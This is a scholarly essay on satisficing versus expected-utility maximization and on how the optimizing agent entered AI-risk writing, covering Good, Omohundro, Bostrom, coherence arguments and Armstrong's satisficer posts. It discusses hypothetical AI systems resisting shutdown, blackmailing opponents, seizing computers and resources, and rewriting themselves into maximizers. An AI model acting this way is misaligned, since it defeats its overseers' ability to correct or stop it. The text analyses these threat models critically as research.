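Russell and Norvig's textbook discusses satisficing briefly. The introduction, in a history of economics, credits Simon with showing that models based on "good enough" decisions describe human behavior better than models of optimal ones. The closing chapter of the second edition calls bounded rationality a descriptive theory of how real agents decide, and satisficing a useful model of people in many cases. But it argues that satisficing does not formally specify an intelligent agent, because the theory does not define "good enough", and that satisficing is only one of many ways to cope with limited resources.

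Russell and Subramanian had reached a similar verdict. They granted that Simon's results had "descriptive value" but found in them no general framework for designing agents. In some problems one could calculate the best aspiration level, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed. In the mail sorter, for example, one would adjust how confident a program must be before it stops reading, without considering a different program.

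Simon could reasonably have disputed the word "descriptive". He had offered his 1955 model as a guide to good decisions as well as an account of actual ones, and used an acceptance level in a chess program. Lecture notes titled *Economic Rationality* present satisficing as a method for choosing, and include the remark that nobody who could equally well optimize would satisfice. But he would have had to agree that satisficing is one method among many, since he had never claimed that people with limited powers always satisfice.

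The objection about "good enough" is partly right, since Simon gave no formula for how the aspiration level should change. He could reply that expected utility theory does not specify what is valuable either. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and as defining the designer's problem. If the designer may supply a utility function, she may also supply a standard for "good enough". Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, already come with one.

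This reply answers the charge that satisficing is uniquely incomplete, but a utility function, once supplied, can rank any two programs, so a designer can tell whether a change is an improvement. A standard only sorts programs into those that pass and those that fail. With a standard of 0.2, both mail-sorting programs pass when the letters arrive at random, although one earns about a fifth more. Simon had conceded in 1955 that judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard. For a science of designing agents, the ability to rank programs is a serious advantage of Russell and Norvig's approach. It doesn't follow that the agents themselves should maximize, since the best program for a given machine may well satisfice.

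Other AI researchers gave Simon more credit. Doyle's encyclopedia article *Bounded Rationality* (1998) connects satisficing with AI's work on problem solving, in which programs try to meet goals instead of maximizing expected utility. It also reports that Simon's and Good's distinctions influenced research on how programs should control their own reasoning. One result was the *anytime algorithm*, which keeps improving its answer and can give its best one so far whenever someone interrupts it. The online glossary for the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms* applies the point to machines, which may have the memory to look further ahead than people can but ultimately face similar situations.

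### Resource-rational analysis

Bounded optimality later returned to psychology as *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020. The researcher lists the procedures a mind could use, estimates how much time and effort each takes, and works out which gives the best results after deducting that time and effort. They compare this prediction with what people do, and revise the list or the estimates if the two differ.

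In "One and Done?" (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues argued that it is often best to decide after imagining only one or a few possibilities. This suggests another way to interpret the guessing experiment, in which 70 percent of the symbols are X's. Suppose a participant recalls one past symbol at random and guesses that symbol. She will be right 58 percent of the time, about as often as real participants are. If she recalls three and guesses the majority symbol, she will be right about 61 percent of the time. But if we subtract 2 percentage points for the effort of each recall, recalling one symbol scores 56 and recalling three scores about 55.

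The apparent error is then the best use of limited effort, but this depends on which procedures the researcher has listed. Always guessing X, for example, would do better and require no recall. A researcher could also choose the costs to fit the behavior, as with search costs. The method is more convincing when researchers measure the costs separately, or change the cost of time or mistakes and predict how people will respond. Lieder and Griffiths take Simon's limits seriously, but unlike Simon, they start by assuming that the mind makes the best use of its limited resources.

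### The fourth edition's change of objective

In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig changed their account of what AI should aim for. They had previously described the goal as building systems that try to maximize expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. They now called this the "standard model", which AI shares with economics, statistics, operations research and control theory. They judged it probably wrong for the long run because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. For example, a chess program able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or take over other computers to improve its chances. They see such behavior as the logical result of making winning the program's only objective.

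They also claim that the rational-agent approach prevailed through most of AI's history, with early agents making definite plans to achieve specific goals. This is true in Newell's sense of rationality, in which an agent acts on what it knows to reach its goals, but misleading if "rational" means maximizing. The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver stopped at the first solution they found.

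Russell and Norvig's remedy is a machine that pursues people's objectives while being uncertain what they are. Suppose a household robot could throw out a pile of old papers. There is a 60 percent chance that the owner wants them gone, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40 percent chance that losing them would be worth −20. Throwing them out has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking first takes time worth 1 to her but lets the robot do what she wants, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the robot asks.

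Russell and Norvig changed what the machine knows about its objective, but it still maximizes. This robot is cautious only because it is unsure what she wants. If it were 99 percent sure that she wanted the papers gone, throwing them out would have an expected value of 9.7 and asking 8.9, so it would not ask.

Russell and Norvig did not take up satisficing, Simon's alternative, although it would suit one of their examples. A self-driving car with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage, because every road carries some risk. They conclude that someone has to decide how much risk to accept for progress. Simon would have set a limit for each, such as arriving within an hour with less than a one-in-a-million chance of injury, and let the car take the first route that met both. The designer would still have to choose the two limits and, if no route met them, decide which one to relax.

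## How the optimizing agent entered writing on AI risk

Russell and Norvig's textbook was one of several routes by which the optimizing agent entered the *AI risk tradition*, the writing on the dangers of very capable AI that runs from I. J. Good to Russell. Good already knew expected utility from statistics. Steve Omohundro took it from economics, and many of Eliezer Yudkowsky's readers learned it partly from research on human error.

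### An intelligence explosion without an optimizer

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

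This argument doesn't require an optimizer. Suppose each machine accepts the first design it finds that is 10 percent better than itself, on some measure of ability. Every machine in the series satisfices, but after 25 generations the newest would be almost eleven times as able as the first. This assumes that improvements of that size never run out, but an optimizer would need them too.

Expected utility appears elsewhere in Good's paper, in a discussion of perception. He thought a rational listener would use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that a speaker had said each possible word, then choose among the words with utilities in mind. He mentioned in passing that the "principle of rationality" meant maximizing expected utility, and added that one also has to allow for the resources used in handling information. (Newell later gave the same name to his own principle, which does not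 include the idea of a best action.) Good had recommended maximizing expected utility since "Rational Decisions" (1952), so he helped develop the model.

The same paper describes a search that stops at a set standard. A library machine would retrieve documents in order of how likely each was to be the one the customer wanted. It might stop after ten documents or once their probabilities added up to more than 0.95, whichever came first. If the first three had probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.12, it would stop after the third, because they total 0.97. Good would have set these thresholds according to the importance of the search.

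Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuits and to learn as a child does, from instruction, reward and punishment. He defined the machine by its abilities and didn't mention goals. Later writers mostly repeated his passage about the intelligence explosion, which doesn't discuss expected utility. According to Gizmodo, discussions of AI rarely leave that passage out, and Yudkowsky quoted it at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

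### Yudkowsky and the research on bias

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he described a goal system in which a subgoal has value only because the machine expects it to serve a higher goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he wrote about a "Really Powerful Optimization Process". In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he treated optimization as steering the future toward a small set of possible outcomes. An optimization process in this sense doesn't have to be a mind, and natural selection is an example of one that isn't.

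Yudkowsky's "optimization" is broader than choosing the best option. Later in 2008 he proposed measuring how strongly a process optimizes by the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one it reached. If that share is 1 in 1,024, the process scores ten bits, because halving the full set ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it. Someone who takes the first option she finds in the top millionth would score about twenty bits, whether or not a better one was available. A satisficer with a high standard can therefore be a powerful optimizer by this measure.

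One of his illustrations has the same feature. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. His prediction holds whether the friend takes the fastest route or the first adequate one that comes to mind.

Expected utility is much more prominent in Yudkowsky's writing about human rationality. From 2006 he wrote essays for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and in 2009 they became the core of LessWrong, a website whose members wanted to reason better. Many of the essays drew on Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics-and-biases program. That program measured people's choices against expected utility, so readers who learned about the errors people make also learned that standard.

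In January 2008, for example, Yudkowsky wrote about a paradox devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. He used a version with these two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $24,000 for certain | A 33 in 34 chance of $27,000 |
| Second choice | A 34 percent chance of $24,000 | A 33 percent chance of $27,000 |

Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. No set of utilities can justify both, because the second choice is the first with every chance of winning multiplied by 0.34, so if A has the higher expected utility in the first, it must also have it in the second. Allais thought this pattern was evidence against the theory, while Yudkowsky thought the people were choosing irrationally.

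One of the rules in Simon's 1953 paper suggests another interpretation. Suppose a woman accepts an option only if her chance of getting nothing is at most 1 percent. In the first choice, she can accept A but not B, which leaves her with nothing almost 3 percent of the time. In the second, both options far exceed that limit, so she needs some other way to decide and may choose the one with the larger prize. This simple procedure produces the usual pair of choices. It may not be a good procedure, but someone who had learned about rationality from Simon would have asked what it was before calling the result an error.

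Bias research probably did more to prepare an audience for the optimizing agent than to introduce the agent into writing on AI risk. Yudkowsky had been designing goal systems for years before LessWrong existed, and Omohundro worked from economics. A reader who thinks of expected utility as the standard that people fail to meet can easily picture a superhuman machine as one that meets it, but the evidence for this influence is mostly that the same people read and wrote about both bias and AI risk.

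### Omohundro's economics

Omohundro, an American computer scientist, explicitly drew his model from economics. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems will converge on a design that arises from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that such systems will come to represent their goals as "economic utility functions" and try to approximate "rational economic behavior". The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives* also names von Neumann's microeconomics as the support for his view.

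Omohundro's main example was a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave it a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also break into other computers and take resources that could help it play. It always has more games to win, whereas the chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in the 1950s looked for an acceptable move in the game it was playing.

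Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in March 2008 and later published a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He traced the foundations of microeconomics to von Neumann and to Robert Aumann, an economist who extended the theory in the early 1960s. He described their main result as a theorem that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it. He added that a self-improving machine would want to remove such weaknesses, and then relied on "the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". Omohundro therefore argued for the optimizer, but he took both the theorem and the meaning of "rational" from economics.

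Part of Omohundro's conclusion was already in his definition of an intelligent system. He defined such a system as one that takes the actions "most likely" to accomplish its goal, and said he didn't care whether it was built from neural nets, production systems (programs made of if-then rules) or theorem provers. The Logic Theorist was a theorem prover, but it stopped at the first proof it found, so it did not meet this definition. Omohundro doesn't mention Simon or satisficing in either the talk or the 2013 article.

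In a 2012 chapter Omohundro went further and called rational economic behavior the foundation of modern AI. He cited Russell and Norvig's textbook and a 2005 book by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter's ideal agent assigns a probability to every environment a computer could simulate, with higher probabilities for simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. For the theory of rationality, Omohundro cited von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Aumann and a microeconomics textbook. By then he could find the same model in both economics and AI. This agreement gives the model less support than it seems to, because Russell and Norvig had also taken their model from decision theory.

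He knew that the calculation was usually impossible. If an agent has S possible sensations and A possible actions at each of N moments, a straightforward search for the best action takes roughly N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps, or 10²¹ when S, A and N are all ten.

To deal with this, he described "rationally-shaped" systems, limited machines whose behavior a fully rational designer has chosen to maximize the designer's expected utility. Suppose a machine is in a corridor with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. The best program always moves left, which requires no thinking. With increasing computing power, the best program would respond to its surroundings, then learn, then plan ahead. The idea is essentially Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality.

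Omohundro thought that limited machines would have nearly the same drives as ideal ones, and pointed out that insects avoid predators with fixed responses. He was right that self-protection doesn't require calculating utility. But the hungry animal in Simon's 1956 paper also kept itself alive, and it rested once it had eaten. A simple creature can protect itself and gather resources without trying to maximize either.

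### A weaker definition of intelligence

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, developed Omohundro's idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He credited Omohundro's "two pioneering papers" and wrote that the underlying idea was the same, but he disliked the word "drive". People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, he observed, even though filing them helps with many other aims.

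Another sign of this influence is that both men argued an AI would usually try to keep its goals from changing, and both listed exceptions.

| Omohundro in 2008 | Bostrom in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Its utility function is about the utility function stored inside it | It has a final goal about its own goals |
| Storing the utility function takes too much space | Storing or processing part of the utility function costs too much |
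| It gains from visibly committing itself to retaliate | It gains from visibly committing itself to keep its promises |
| | Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them |

But Bostrom assumed less about the agent. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so even the General Problem Solver would have some. He allowed that a superintelligent agent might still not be fully rational in every domain. He also considered systems so alien that they had nothing clearly like beliefs or desires.

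Bostrom also uses the language of optimization elsewhere in the paper, where he writes about a search for "instrumentally optimal plans" and, as in the table, about an agent's utility function. Of his three examples of strange goals, an agent could finish counting the grains of sand on Boracay, but not calculating digits of pi indefinitely or making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom's central claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that certain things, such as survival, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A satisficer wouldn't necessarily do so, because if its plan already seemed good enough, it would have no reason to take another step just to raise its chances. The thesis therefore assumes slightly more than skill at means-ends reasoning, though much less than perfect maximization, since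 Bostrom says only that many agents are likely to behave this way.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. It describes an ideal agent that maximizes expected utility, though Bostrom notes that no real system can meet this standard. He discusses satisficing later in the book, when he considers giving an AI limited goals.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell presented the optimizing agent as an old idea of rational action that AI had applied to machines. He traced the idea from Aristotle through the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli to von Neumann and Morgenstern. He also discussed Good's intelligence explosion and the dangerous subgoals that Omohundro had described. He then argued that the inherited model was a mistake and proposed instead a maximizer that is uncertain about its objective, a remedy he and Norvig later included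 in their textbook.

### An idealized person

The engineer Eric Drexler made a more basic criticism in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), observing that studies of superintelligence typically imagined AI as the mind of a rational agent pursuing a utility function. They used "an abstraction initially developed as an idealized model of human decision makers", but he thought actual AI systems were quite unlike minds.

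Drexler proposed thinking of AI instead as a collection of services, in which agents would be one kind of product among many. Translation is one service, and developing new services is another, so AI could speed up its own development without any single machine improving itself.

His criticism is awkward for writers who had tried hard not to imagine machines as people. Bostrom began his 2012 paper by warning against this, and quoted Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women, as though insects were attracted to women the way men are. The warning was about a machine's goals. A machine whose only goal is to count sand is very strange in that respect, but it still has the structure of an idealized person, with one mind, lasting goals of its own and a free choice of how to reach them.

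Drexler also denied that high intelligence implies a wish to optimize anything broad, and argued that even trivial agents can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A translation program could have consistent preferences about the sentence in front of it and none about anything else. A system made of rational agents also need not maximize a utility function. Suppose three programs vote on options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each program's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Omohundro had similarly said in his talk that conflicts between rational parts often make the whole irrational, but he expected such systems to become rational in time.

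Drexler's diagnosis fits Omohundro well, but it fits Yudkowsky and Good less well. Yudkowsky drew on natural selection, which is nothing like an idealized person, and Good came to expected utility through the general problem of weighing evidence.

A borrowed model can still be the right one. Dantzig developed the simplex method for the Air Force, and it finds the cheapest diet just as reliably. If agents that depart from expected utility can be exploited, that applies to machines as well as people. The model might even suit machines better. In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman suggested that AI might come closer than people to the ideal agent of economics, and they called such a machine *machina economicus*. Much of Simon's evidence against economic man concerned people's slow arithmetic and limited attention, although his argument that problems can be too large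 for any chooser also applies to computers.

The model's origin therefore doesn't show that it is wrong. The origin does matter when an author builds maximizing into a definition, as Omohundro did with "most likely", because that step then needs separate support. Drexler also made an engineering claim, that people could get most of what they want from advanced AI without building agents of this kind. Even if every lasting agent would eventually become an optimizer, people would still have to decide whether to build one.

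## The arguments that capable AI will become an optimizer

Writers on AI risk have given four arguments that capable machines will be optimizers. The arguments are based on the losses that inconsistent agents suffer, the ability of machines to rewrite themselves, the pressures of markets and training, and the difficulty of predicting an agent much smarter than oneself.

### Avoiding sure losses

The *coherence argument* has three steps:

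1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. A very capable AI will not accept such a series of trades.
3. Its preferences will therefore satisfy the axioms, and it will behave as if it maximized expected utility.

Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that seems to prefer a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. Suppose it starts with an apple and $1.00, and pays a penny for each swap.

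| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Banana | $0.99 |
| 2 | Banana | Carrot | $0.98 |
| 3 | Carrot | Apple | $0.97 |

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer, and the seller can start again.

This is a good argument against circular preferences. But an agent can avoid them and still not maximize expected utility, because the axioms also require *complete* preferences. Given any two options, the agent must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that incomplete preferences need not lead to any loss.

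In Simon's example, a man compares jobs by salary and climate and never combines the two into one number. Job 1 pays $9,000 and has a climate of 3, while job 3 pays $6,500 and has a climate of 9. He prefers neither. He isn't indifferent between them either, because then an extra $100 for job 1 would make him prefer it, and it doesn't. If he holds an offer of job 1 and someone lets him exchange it for job 3, he may agree, since he has no preference against it. If the same person then lets him exchange job 3 for job 1 with a salary of $8,900, and he agrees again, he has the job he started with at $100 less.

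He can avoid the loss by following a rule Thornley proposes, which is never to choose anything worse than an option he has already turned down. He gave up job 1 at $9,000, so he refuses it at $8,900 and keeps job 3. This doesn't go against his preferences, since he never preferred job 1 at $8,900 to job 3. Thornley proves that the rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences if those preferences contain no circles or similar inconsistencies and the agent knows which trades are coming and can think ahead. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still lose, but so may an expected-utility maximizer in the same position.

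One reply is that the man now looks like a maximizer to an observer, because his two choices are the ones he would make if he valued each point of climate at $417 or more. Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behavior. However, if the man had started with job 3 and exchanged it for job 1, he would have looked like someone who valued a point at less than $417. An observer could find a price to fit whichever choices he made, but could not have used that price to predict them.

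Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Thornley's post that every theorem has assumptions, and proved a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose an agent can put a price on every switch between situations, and would pay to switch from X to Y and from Y to Z. If no cycle of trades can drain its money, it must demand payment to switch from Z back to X. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. Shah agreed that completeness is open to doubt, and that coherence theorems alone are not enough to argue for AI risk. The argument also needs a case that the AI will have goals, which he thought plausible on other grounds. By the end they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

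Yudkowsky defended the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where he asked why anyone should use expected utility, apart from its being in all the textbooks. He answered, in a passage Thornley quotes, that a large family of theorems point to expected utility from different directions, and that no rival has comparable support. This is a reason to take expected utility seriously, but the theorems can't support completeness if they assume it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made it an axiom. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, does concern avoidable losses, but it also assumes complete preferences. According to Thornley, the money pumps for the other axioms in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) assume them too.

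Bales also doubts the second step. To money-pump an AI, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and control the goods it wants. A swindler would often find it easier to lie, which works on expected-utility maximizers too. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive. The effort that goes into making an AI immune to every possible money pump could instead go into making it better at its work.

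Even if all three steps are correct, we may learn little from the conclusion. Suppose the fruit trader valued a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Then it got what it wanted each time, and the three cents were a fair price. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives a positive value to every action the agent takes and zero to all others. Bales concludes that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps us predict its behavior only if we already know roughly what it is likely to care about.

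The argument also has little bearing on satisficing. The owner of the house who takes the first offer above $15,000 may consistently prefer more money to less, in which case nobody can use her as a money pump. She satisfices because of how she searches for offers, while the argument is about how an agent chooses among the options it already has.

The coherence argument does establish a weaker claim. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed if it starts with some goals. Bales expects this pressure to be greatest in situations that the AI meets often and that carry a real risk of exploitation.

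### Machines that rewrite themselves

Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to detect that its inconsistencies wasted resources and to remove them by replacing its old way of deciding with an explicit utility function.

The last step of the argument is weak because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that a machine would try to satisfy their axioms. A machine that is not yet a maximizer has to use its current standards to decide whether to become one. A maximizer would want to eliminate even a tiny avoidable loss, but another kind of agent might not care. People fall for extended warranties and marketing tricks, but they seldom lose money to the same trick repeatedly, so they have little reason to change their whole way of choosing.

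Rewriting itself as a maximizer may also be risky for the machine, because a maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. Suppose a purchasing program loses $10 a year through inconsistent choices and is expected to run for five more years, so a rewrite would save it $50. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the new utility function would omit something worth $100,000 to the program, the expected cost of the rewrite is $100. Even by the standard of expected utility, the program should stay as it is.

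Bales describes another drawback. To build a successor without circular preferences, the fruit trader has to overrule one of its own preferences, for example by making the successor prefer carrots to apples. The successor will then pay a penny to exchange an apple for a carrot, which is a waste of money by the original's preferences, since the original would pay a penny to do the reverse.

A defender of Omohundro could answer that these drawbacks matter less as machines become more powerful. If the purchasing program lost $1,000 a year instead of $10, the rewrite would be worth the risk. Competitors who looked for weaknesses would also increase the losses from leaving them in place. And a satisficer might accept the rewrite because it was good enough.

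Omohundro showed that a machine could reason its way to an explicit utility function, with each step serving the goals it already had. To show that capable machines would usually do so, he needed to assume that they could write their goals down safely and would find it worth the effort to remove small losses.

### Selection by markets and training

An optimizer might appear even if nobody wants one. Bales describes three pressures on AI systems: developers work to make them more capable, the less capable ones fall out of use, and AI helps to improve the next generation. If systems that waste resources do worse, those that remain should come closer to maximizing expected utility over time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so gives it an explicit objective.

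But a system may not pursue what it was rewarded for in training. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes external optimization, for the reward that developers use in training, from internal optimization, for whatever the system learns to pursue. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys as well. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This agent might still have been maximizing something, though the wrong thing. Other agents might learn a collection of habits that don't maximize anything.

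The type of selection matters too. Suppose a company tests three programs on 100 tasks. The Maximizer works on each task until it can't find a better answer. The Satisficer stops at the first answer that passes a check, and the Guesser doesn't check its answers.

| | Tasks solved | Computing cost | Profit at $5 per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 97 | $400 | $85 |
| Satisficer | 95 | $100 | $375 |
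| Guesser | 60 | $80 | $220 |

If the company keeps every program that solves at least 90 tasks, it keeps both the Maximizer and the Satisficer. If it keeps only the program that solves the most tasks, it keeps the Maximizer, and if it keeps only the most profitable one, it keeps the Satisficer. So even a company that maximizes its own profit may select a program that satisfices, for the same reason that Russell and Subramanian's best program for a given machine need not calculate the best action.

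Some tasks also have a limit on how well they can be done. A program that looks up its moves in a table can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so further selection for better play would not turn it into a planner. The selection argument is stronger for open-ended work such as trading or research, where a system that searches further may keep finding something better. It is also stronger when computing is cheap. If the Maximizer's costs fell from $400 to $4 and the others' costs fell in proportion, the Maximizer would earn $481 and the Satisficer $474.

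Selection therefore supports the prediction that AI systems will become very good at whatever developers and customers measure. Whether they do this by maximizing depends on how many resources further search takes and how much it can still improve the result.

### Thorstad on the cost of coherence

The selection argument assumes that a more capable system will also be more coherent. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who works on bounded rationality, gives a reason to doubt this in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2021). He argues that agents with limited powers must choose between ways of thinking that promote coherence and ways that promote accuracy.

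For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain for every day of the year can easily stay consistent, but her forecasts will be poor. She would do better to use radar for tomorrow and long-run averages for next month. But different methods might lead her to give Saturday a 40 percent chance of rain and the whole weekend only 35 percent, which is inconsistent because the weekend includes Saturday.

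Bales draws on Thorstad's work to argue that a more intelligent AI agent notices more differences between options, so its preferences can violate the axioms in more ways. An agent that distinguishes 10 options has 120 sets of three in which its preferences could form a circle, while one that distinguishes 1,000 has about 166 million. Bales also mentions an observation from psychology that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

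Thorstad's trade-off between accuracy and coherence applies to a fixed amount of thinking. A machine with a million times more computing power than a person could be both more accurate and more coherent, just as a richer household can spend more on both food and rent. But how coherent the machine becomes depends on how it uses the extra power. If it takes on larger problems, it may have little power left over for coherence.

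Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly accepts that real agents are limited, and asks how much of the classical model still applies. *Math for AI safety* considers the assumption of unlimited computing a serious drawback of that model and discusses an alternative from neuroscience, which treats agents as active predictors of their environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that an AI can be an agent even if it maximizes only approximately, and that agency involves more than maximizing expected utility.

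*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes "approximately" precise. A bounded AI rules out an option only if another has an expected utility that is higher by more than a fixed amount, λ. Suppose three options have expected utilities of 100, 97 and 80, and λ is 5. An observer who knows this can predict that the AI won't choose the third, but not which of the other two it will choose. Such an AI is a more realistic maximizer, but it still isn't a satisficer. A satisficer with a standard of 75 might choose any of the three, depending on which it found first.

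Thorstad has since turned to a different part of the case for AI risk in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He leaves aside whether AI systems will optimize and argues that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A maximizer whose utility function included those values might behave the same way, so his objection applies whether or not capable machines become optimizers.

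### Predicting a superior agent

An amateur who plays chess against a much stronger program can't predict its moves, but he can predict that it will win. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses this example to argue that we can foresee some results of a very capable AI's plans without foreseeing the plans. One can extend the example to argue that the amateur should model the program as making no mistakes. If he sees a better move than the one he expects it to play, the program has probably seen it too, so he can't name any mistake it will make.

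This is sensible advice for the amateur. Someone guarding a building should likewise plan for an intruder who finds every weakness the guard can think of. Bales, citing Yudkowsky, suggests that an AI might act as if it maximized expected utility in most of its dealings with people, because it would only need to avoid mistakes that people could exploit.

An agent can make mistakes even if an observer can't predict them. Few amateurs could have found an error in Garry Kasparov's games, but anyone who had modeled him as perfect would have been surprised when Deep Blue beat him. Unlike the accidents in Muth's pig market, unpredictable mistakes in a choice don't average out to zero, because a mistaken choice can only leave the agent below the best result it could have had. An observer who expects mistakes but can't say which ones should predict that the agent will fall short of that result by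 some unknown amount.

The reasoning resembles Friedman's defense of "as if" models in economics, but economists can check such a model against the decisions people make, and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet. Saying "as if" also doesn't remove the problem of computation. Bales reports an argument that an agent which *always* behaved as if it maximized expected utility would have to solve a problem too large for any computer. He replies that a good approximation may be possible, or that an agent may describe the world coarsely enough to make the calculation manageable.

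In the chess example, winning is evidence of the program's skill but not of maximizing, because a strong enough program could also win by playing the first move that reached a high acceptance level. This distinction matters when theorists use the idealized agent to predict something more specific than success. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes from the start that the agent maximizes expected utility, though it allows the agent any final goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise define their agent as one that "simply takes the best possible strategy", and show that it will tend to take resources even from regions of the world it doesn't care about.

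Suppose such an agent has ten units of energy and could take five more, without giving anything up, from a region it doesn't care about. If its utility rises with every unit it uses, its best strategy is to take all five. If it instead looks for the first plan that meets a set standard, and ten units are certain to be enough, it doesn't need to take any more.

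## Satisficing agents in AI safety research

An agent that stops at ten of fifteen available units of energy because ten are enough seems safer than one that takes them all. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, agreed in a short October 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong 2011). But he argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program would probably be as dangerous as a maximizer. He also wrote much of the later discussion. The LessWrong tag page *Satisficer* lists 17 posts on the subject up to March 2024, five of them his.

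### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Armstrong's satisficer has a utility function but is content once its *expected* utility reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9, it is content when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. His argument runs as follows:

1. The satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches the target.
2. A maximizer with the same utility function always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and an equally able satisficer sometimes doesn't. Replacing the satisficer with a maximizer therefore can't lower expected utility, unless others would punish the agent for being a maximizer.
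3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches the target, it could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan.
4. If the plan is complicated and rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier route.

This argument is weaker than the post's title, because it shows that rewriting is acceptable to the satisficer but not that the satisficer prefers it. Several commenters pointed out that an agent whose present plan already reaches the target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would be enough to meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not.

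One commenter described a case in which a satisficer seems able to meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that after a win she would take the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected total is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and get 10, for an expected total of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

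Armstrong liked the example and added a note about it to his post. But Sally could decide before the toss to refuse the first prize, and if she can keep to that decision, she reaches 9 without rewriting anything. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer that chooses complete strategies in advance would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. Sally does so here only because 9 is the most anyone can expect from this show. With a target of 8.5, both strategies would be good enough, and she would have no reason to choose the better one.

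Her mistake is to keep the same standard after the toss. To average 9, she needs 10 when she wins to make up for the 8 she gets when she loses. A satisficer that raised its standard to 10 after winning would meet its target and still be a satisficer.

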